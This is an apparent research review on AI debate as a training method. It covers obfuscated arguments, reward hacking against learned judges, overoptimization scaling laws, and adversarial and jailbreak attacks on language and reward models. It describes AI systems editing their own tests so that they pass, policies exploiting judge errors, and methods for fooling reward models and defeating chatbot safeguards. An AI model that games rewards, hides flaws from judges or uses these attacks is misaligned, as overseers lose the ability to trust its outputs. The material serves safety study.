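# What reward hacking against learned judges shows about obfuscated arguments in AI debate

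## Debate, learned judges and obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal is appealing because if an opponent can expose false statements, true ones should earn more reward. The best-known objection is that training will reward obfuscated arguments if they win debates. These are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither model can find the mistake.

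Researchers have not settled whether trained debaters would produce obfuscated arguments. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of AI training, where models trained with an automated judge often learn to fool it. Whether this predicts obfuscated arguments in debate depends on how each failure arises.

### Training on a judge's verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. Each answer gets a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats with new questions, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

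On some tasks a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the code. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list tasks where no such check exists, including summarizing long documents and open-ended research. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer to these tasks, so developers use a learned judge, which is a trained model that scores outputs. It may be a reward model, which learns from a sample of human verdicts to predict the rest, or an ordinary language model instructed to grade. The second arrangement is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In many experiments the judge is frozen, meaning that it doesn't change while the policy trains against it.

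Learned judges make mistakes, some of them systematic. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound confident. Early in training, a few confident wrong answers score higher than some hesitant right ones, so the policy shifts slightly towards confidence. This shift increases its reward, and the next update pushes it further the same way, because the training process does not separate reward for correct answers from reward for a confident tone.

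Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of by doing the task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that edit the test cases for their own code so that every test passes. A judge exploit is narrower. It is an output or habit, such as the confident wrong answer, that makes a judge give a wrong verdict on the material in front of it. Editing the tests is reward hacking but not a judge exploit, because no judge misread an argument.

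To observe this, an experimenter needs ground truth, a trusted measure of correctness that isn't used in the reward. Experimenters usually choose mathematics problems with known answers. Typically, the judge's score and the true accuracy rise together for a while, then the score keeps rising while accuracy falls. This later stage is called overoptimization. A developer without ground truth sees only the rising score and, as Kenton and colleagues point out, cannot tell at which step to stop.

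How soon the curves diverge depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard the procedure selects or trains for a high score. Reinforcement learning increases this pressure with every step. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If one output in 5,000 triggers a serious error in the judge, four draws will almost never include one, while 10,000 draws will about 86% of the time. A judge that looks reliable on ordinary outputs can therefore fail badly on selected ones.

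### What an opponent adds

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One side gains exactly what the other loses. Many later experiments simplify the opening by having a proposer give and defend an answer while a critic attacks it. If the proposer receives a reward of r from the judge's verdict, the critic receives 1 − r. Removing the critic leaves a single policy training on the judge's verdict. This is the single-player baseline, which debate researchers also call consultancy.

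The debate serves mainly to produce a training signal. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the turns of a debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alaska's advocate replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument down to a fact that someone can check, so the judge never sees a full list of considerations for and against each place. A debater who abandons the line, for example by switching to Hawaii, should lose. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice watching two Go masters can't evaluate a single move but can count the score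 at the end.

Recursion makes the idea precise by splitting a claim into subclaims, the smaller claims it rests on, and then arguing about just one of them. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some very large number. The proposer states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false. The critic identifies a false half-count, the proposer splits that half in the same way, and so on until a single number remains. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. A range of a million numbers takes twenty rounds, and the judge only has to do some subtraction and one primality test.

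*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to practice. A proposer submits a large software change, and the critic objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic picks out a single call to an outside library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

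Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a measure of what the turns buy. Write H for the judge, treated as a fast algorithm that outputs 1 for "accept", and q for the question. A judge alone can settle whatever H(q) settles. With one policy that searches for a persuasive answer x, the judge can handle any question of the form "is there an x with H(q, x) = 1?", which covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Add a critic who may give any reply y, and the proposer wins only if

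∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, only if some answer survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that when the number of turns may grow in step with the size of the question (polynomially, in the technical sense), the game covers all of PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and perfect play in a Go game of limited length is among them.

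This was the reason to hope that a weak judge could supervise strong debaters. The debaters do the hard work of answering the question, and the judge only has to settle the last small dispute. The hope depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They thought the same reasoning would make automated judges practical. Judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so a model that predicts human verdicts would not need to be as capable as the debaters. They also acknowledged that the theorem idealizes both sides, since it assumes a limited judge that never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power.

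The critic needs unlimited computing power in the prime-counting game because it has to name the false half at every round, and a million numbers take twenty rounds. A critic who knows only that the total is wrong cannot do that.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in 2020, described what follows when the debaters have ordinary limits. They had been running debates about physics problems with human players, and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An argument is obfuscated, on their account, when:

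- both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong;
- a small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid;
- the argument is too large for anyone to find a flaw by going through it in a naive way;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so that the critic can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They also require that a debater defending a long, correct argument be unable to convince the judge that the opponent could be expected to point out any flaw in it. If the judge were convinced, the opponent's failure to name a flaw would count in favour of the honest argument, and the judge could tell it apart from an obfuscated one.

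A few random spot checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who examines 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and needs to examine 500 for an even chance. Recursion does not help a critic who is guessing. Ten halvings narrow 1,000 steps to one, but a critic who picks halves blindly will pick the right one all ten times only about once in a thousand tries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods from Google DeepMind, likewise describes the critic as unable to do better than random guessing.

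Obfuscation requires an argument that a single hidden error can overturn, and length alone does not make an argument that fragile. Li and colleagues contrast two arguments that rest on a majority of published papers. In the first, the proposer claims that two thirds of the papers support a conclusion when no majority does. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported, which is a quarter of those the proposer counts as supporting. Each random check of those papers therefore has a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and twenty checks would miss it about 0.3% of the time. In the second, the proposer claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion. One misreported paper would overturn that majority, so the critic has to check all 50.

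Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding the two factors is far beyond any publicly known method, but showing that they exist is easy, because a primality test can establish that a number is composite without finding its factors. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test and reports that the number is composite. To prove that the test is correct, the debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test never errs in identifying composites.

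The dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors because none is smaller than a number X and none is larger, choosing X so that the two assertions look equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but doesn't know which. If it could reliably tell, it could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges and eventually factor RSA-2048. When the dishonest debater splits a range further, nearly every piece that anyone examines contains no factors. *Debate update* also notes that the dishonest debater can closely mimic the honest debater's complaint by replying that the proof of the primality test also contains an error somewhere, though it cannot tell where.

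The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims to know that the other's contains a mistake. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one. A judge who believes any argument in which the critic has shown no flaw will accept the false answer, but rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw would also mean rejecting long honest ones.

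Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause problems in a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. An honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a flaw is good evidence for the proof but no evidence for the list of factor-free ranges. Judges could then reject arguments of the second type. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes again conceded this but still worried about the general problem, because in subjects such as physics the dishonest argument might not look strange.

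They expect obfuscation outside number theory because they have a recipe for constructing it. A debater starts with the answer it must defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has roughly even odds if the answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, asserts that the subclaim implies the answer, and then defends each assertion in the same way. In formal logic, exactly one of the two assertions is false whenever the answer is false. Suppose the proposer defends a false statement F by asserting "A" and "A implies F", where A has even odds of being true. If A is false, the implication is true, since logic counts any implication with a false premise as true. If A is true, the implication is false. A critic who does not know whether A is true therefore cannot tell which assertion is false.

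The next layer works the same way. To defend any assertion P, the proposer picks a new statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, then asserts "B implies P" and "(B implies P) implies P". Both hold if P is true, and exactly one fails if P is false. After ten layers there are 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and each has the same chance of being the false one.

This recipe for obfuscated arguments may be limited because it needs many statements that neither debater can settle. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an essay on the complexity theory of the problem, notes that an obfuscated argument must spread its chance of error over many parts. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere. Barnes told Filan that the group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can build such arguments at will.

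### The inference from hacked judges

Reward hacking enters at this point because it seems to supply the missing evidence. Perhaps human debaters construct obfuscated arguments only with effort, but training is good at turning up whatever a judge rewards. The inference runs:

1. Optimization against a learned judge finds the judge's errors.
2. The judge in a debate is a learned judge.
3. An obfuscated argument for a false answer wins before such a judge.
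4. Training debaters will therefore find obfuscated arguments.

Few dispute that debate judges will be learned models. Irving and colleagues planned to train models on human verdicts and let those models decide most debates, and Barnes described the same arrangement to Filan, with reinforcement learning run against the resulting reward model. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) gives the practical reason, which is that the judge has to be fast and work at scale. The paper adds that training for debate, by definition, encourages models to persuade the judge, so one might expect strong models to find ways to exploit a weaker judge.

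The argument depends more on the claim that obfuscated arguments win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats them as the primary way for debate to fail. If they are a winning strategy, a debate can reach a different verdict from the one that fully expanding the argument would give. The nearest published statement of the conclusion is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remark that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and is therefore "a likely attractor state in some settings." The debaters in those experiments were humans, not trained models. In the comments under *Debate update*, one commenter raises the possibility that machine-learning models could manage the strategy even where humans are not naturally good at it.

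Cases of reward hacking differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a debate, and four questions bring out the differences:

- What was optimized, and how hard? Picking the best of four answers is weak pressure. Thousands of training steps, or a search procedure with direct access to the judge's scores, can reach outputs that no ordinary sample contains.
- Was the judge frozen? An error in a frozen judge pays for as long as training lasts. A developer who keeps retraining the judge on fresh mistakes removes some errors along the way, though the new judge will have its own.
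- Was an opponent present? Single-player training gives nobody a reward for pointing out that an answer is wrong. A critic does earn one, but it can also earn reward by talking the judge out of a correct answer.
- Could a critic of similar ability have located the flaw? If a policy wins with a confident wrong sum, a critic can name the line that contains the slip. Against a thousand factor-free ranges it cannot. Flaw location, the ability to say which step is wrong as opposed to knowing that the conclusion is, is what an obfuscated argument takes away from the critic, and fooling a judge does not by itself require it.

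The only experiment in the original debate proposal shows why the last question should be asked separately. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from six of its inked pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit it had committed to in advance. They took turns revealing inked pixels, three each, and the debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

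The debaters chose their pixels by a tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the frozen judge. This put the judge under heavy pressure, but an opponent was there to counter it. The honest side won 88.9% of the games. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%.

The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Search had found the judge's weak spots, much as the inference would predict. Yet the honest debater could see the refutation, because a 5 is blank in an area where an 8 has a stroke. Revealing one blank pixel from that area would have exposed the lie, but the rules allowed the debaters to reveal only pixels with ink. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction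 was the likely cause of the pattern.

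## Reward models optimized past the point of usefulness

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI produced the standard measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tracked how true quality rises and then falls as a policy with no opponent gains score from a frozen reward model, and fitted simple formulas to the curves.

### A large model in place of the truth

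Curves like these need more quality judgments than Gao and colleagues could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the ground truth and called it the gold model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for testing, to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

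Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model served only as ground truth. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A negative gold score therefore means that optimization left the policy worse than it started.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

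As a measure of optimization pressure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π.

If every answer the new policy gives is 20 times as likely as it was under the old policy, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit when divergence is calculated with natural logarithms). An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

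For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be the share of answers that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and with n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The same calculation applies when an experimenter picks a debater's best argument out of n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound in general. For example, a policy that always gives the same answer has zero divergence for any n.

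Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Best-of-16 sampling gives d = 1.35 and best-of-1,000 gives d = 2.43, so taking about 60 times as many samples moves the policy less than twice as far.

### The fitted laws and their peaks

Two formulas described the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

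In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the losses grow. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and the whole gain would be gone at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly safe way to optimize against a reward model, since nobody draws that many samples.

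For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. The slope reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Continued training alone can take the policy that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before testing it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it successfully predicted the results. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support, because they picked it from several candidates by fit, and it must be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits policies trained directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

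Estimating α and β takes gold scores, so the formulas are no help without ground truth.

### Larger proxies, more data and stronger policies

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the true reward peaked. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across proxy sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. The peak's location depends on an exponent with β in the denominator, so even a modest reduction in β moves the peak much further out.

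More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the pressure a proxy can bear. They proved that, when true rewards follow a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

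√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Moving the policy further than about ln M nats therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Data buys room slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the usable divergence and raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with M fitted closely, although for the smallest proxies plain ln M fitted about as well as its square root. They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did not train one.

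A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a less dependable guide to how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust. But when Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with language-model judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they found that the more accurate judge was often the worse one to train against.

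The result on policy size bears on the worry that strong debaters will exploit a weak judge. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits a judge faster, though it rests on only two sizes, both small by present standards.

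KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same scores as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence, partly because training changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score instead.

### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and active exploitation

A proxy can fail under selection in several ways, which Gao and colleagues took from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus an independent error Z, both following bell curves centred on zero. Among outputs with proxy score s, the average true score is

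s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If true quality and the proxy's noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. Stronger selection still raises true quality, so this kind of noise inflates the proxy score but never makes the gold score fall.

A downturn can come from outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in training. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind to account for most of β, and noise to account for how far α falls below the proxy's own slope, but they did not test this division separately. A feature that accompanies quality without causing it, as length might accompany informativeness, would look the same as noise in their curves.

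Active exploitation means the policy manipulates the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws might no longer hold once models can.

The curves can therefore rule out some explanations but cannot identify a single cause. A fall in the gold score rules out normally distributed noise as the whole cause. Noise with more frequent extreme errors is harder to rule out. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that if very large errors are common enough, selecting for a high proxy score ends up selecting almost purely for error, and true quality falls back to its starting point. Independent noise cannot push quality below that point, because a higher true score never makes an output less likely to be selected. If the gold score falls below its starting point, the errors must be related to the content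 of the outputs. Either deliberate deception or an accidental habit could produce such a fall.

### When a KL penalty helps

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, from the reward. The best policy under this penalty has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

If the proxy scores an answer one point too high, that answer becomes e^(1/λ) times too likely relative to a correctly scored answer. That is a factor of about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the whole policy, the loss from using a proxy instead of the gold reward also grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/λ. The paper also gives the highest reward possible at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, and common reinforcement learning algorithms fell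 well short.

The harm an error does also depends on which answers it affects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best answers with one that reverses the ranking of the worst. Quality collapsed under the first proxy as the divergence grew, while the second proxy's errors had little effect.

Kwa and colleagues identified a case in which the KL penalty fails altogether. Suppose that once in every t/c answers, a policy gives an answer whose reward is too high by a very large amount t. This raises its average reward by about c. If q is the chance that the starting policy gives an answer with an error that large, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q). When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, this divergence goes to zero as t grows, so the policy can get the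 extra reward with almost no penalty. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of the models scored highly. The only strings they found were so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by about 0.02.

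Experiments disagree about how much the penalty achieves in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it worked only like stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a clear benefit when the reward came from a learned judge. They also tested gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where small changes to the policy alter its score a great deal. Their results, in per cent, were:

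| Source of reward | Policy size | Measure | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3B | Win rate | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | Maths accuracy | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy and made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. This fits the view in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the penalty is "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward itself.

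The penalty helps even less when the judge only accepts or rejects, as a debate judge does. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that, at the optimum, training makes every accepted answer to a question more likely by the same factor. If a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong before training, a quarter are wrong afterwards, whatever the value of λ. Real training departs from this optimum because updates on one question also change the answers to others, so the share of wrong answers among those accepted can rise or fall.

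A KL penalty discourages outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, whether they are true or false, so it works better against gibberish than against fluent false arguments. If one in 20 of the starting policy's answers were already obfuscated arguments, a policy that produced only such arguments could stay within about 3 nats of the original.

### Several judges, or a retrained one

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this to Gao and colleagues' setup. How well it works depends on how far the errors are shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, begin from a standard formula. If J judges each have error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

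σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and a hundred reduce it to about 50%. Adding more judges never brings it below half. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly concluded that policies trained against an ensemble approach the results of the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but that reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

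Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, their scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires some outside measure of quality. An obfuscated argument is a likely source of shared error, since every judge on the panel will probably miss a flaw that neither debater can find.

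A developer can also retrain the proxy on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of retraining each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k, a gain that grows more slowly with each round, and does not reduce the noise reflected in α. The estimate was expected to fail beyond some number of rounds. In later simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization diminished from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

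### Errors that a gold model cannot register

Gao and colleagues show which answer a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picks from n samples for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it picked "A sponge". With n between 100 and 1,000, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. This is a small example of overoptimization, and any critic could have pointed out that a tornado does not hold water.

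With n = 30,000, the winning answer was "a pothole." The gold model scored this wrong answer 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

This limitation is decisive for debate because the gold curve falls only when the gold model gives the finished text a lower score. If a policy wrote a false argument whose flaw the gold model also missed, both curves would rise and the experiment would record an improvement. So a steep fall is not evidence of obfuscated arguments, and they may be present even if the curve never falls.

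The size of a fall also doesn't indicate its cause. The same α and β could describe a policy that answers riddles with tornadoes or one that writes long proofs with a single bad step. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to give the losing outputs to a critic of similar ability and record whether it can identify the error. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues did this.

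## Adversarial inputs in discrete spaces: text and Go

Debate might seem safer than other uses of neural networks because debaters can only use words. The best-known methods of fooling a network change thousands of pixel values in an image by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with text. If a judge's errors are much harder to find in text, training might rarely lead debaters to them.

### Fooling an image classifier

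An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image with a change that a person could hardly see. They computed the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image.

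The method works because a classifier computes its scores as a smooth function of the pixel values. An attacker can therefore calculate the gradient, which measures how much a score would rise or fall if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that pushes the classifier toward an error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and every weight has size w. If an attacker changes each value by ε in the worst direction, the score moves by

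n · w · ε.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √n · w · ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so the worst change has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a chosen change that is no larger.

### Why text resisted the same method

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gradient may point to a small change in a token's internal representation, but usually no token matches the changed representation, and the nearest one may have a quite different effect. Trying every string is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens.

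Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how well the text attacks of the time worked on chatbots. They tried two leading methods, each of which could add at most 30 tokens to a conversation to make the model produce a toxic phrase. The stronger method succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output.

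Either safety training had made Vicuna robust, or the attacks were too weak to reveal its weaknesses. To find out which was more likely, Carlini and colleagues built tests that had a known solution. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which word GPT-2 wrote next. They kept cases where a particular next word turned up about once in a million tries. Brute force had already found a sequence that produced this word, so any attack that failed the test had missed a solution that existed.

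The stronger attack passed 11% of these tests and the weaker one 3%. When Carlini and colleagues let the attacks use ten times as many tokens as the known solutions, the pass rates rose only to 31% and 10%. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore very poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked four chatbots that accept images as well as text. These systems convert an image into continuous numbers before passing it to the language model, so an attacker can follow gradients from the chatbot's reply back to the pixels. The attack succeeded every time on all four. They conjectured that a better search would do the same to text-only chatbots.

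### Better searches on the same models

The conjecture held up within about a month. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to suggest changes to a text and then tested the suggestions directly. On Vicuna, their search produced an exact target phrase in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for the best earlier method they tried. The better search found existing exploits that earlier methods had missed.

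Many of the attacks also worked on models that the search had never used. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models were especially susceptible because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If models related in this way share weaknesses, a judge from the same family as the debaters may be riskier than an unrelated one.

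Gradients have since become less important for attacking text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still found gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly. One of their methods trained a language model to write attacks, using reinforcement learning. Another kept the most promising attacks and had a language model revise them. With these methods, gradient attacks and human testers, they defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak searches.

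People still did better than the automated search. On a subset of the tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 competition entrants collectively succeeded every time. With images, by contrast, a simple algorithm outperforms any human attacker.

Attacks that a model learns to write also transfer well. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the best attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 90–91% of the time against GPT-4.1, its opponent in training, and 82–93% of the time against three models it had not trained on. Search algorithms are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed better ones than researchers had published. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and becomes weaker as search improves.

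Most of these success rates depend on an automated judge deciding whether a reply was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a search guided by such a judge may find text that exploits the judge's errors without producing anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

### Attacks on models that score text

A debate judge has to give a verdict, so a reward model is a closer analogy for it than a chatbot that breaks its rules. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts an attack on a reward model as successful if an edited version of a worse answer outscores the better answer. The search tried 256 edits at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates for one answer. Smaller search budgets made the models look more robust than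 they were.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find a reward model's errors. They rewarded it for answers that the target model scored above its usual level but a second reward model scored very low. Answers that produced such strong disagreement were probably bad. Although the policy had only 8 billion parameters, it fooled three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion, more than 80% of the time.

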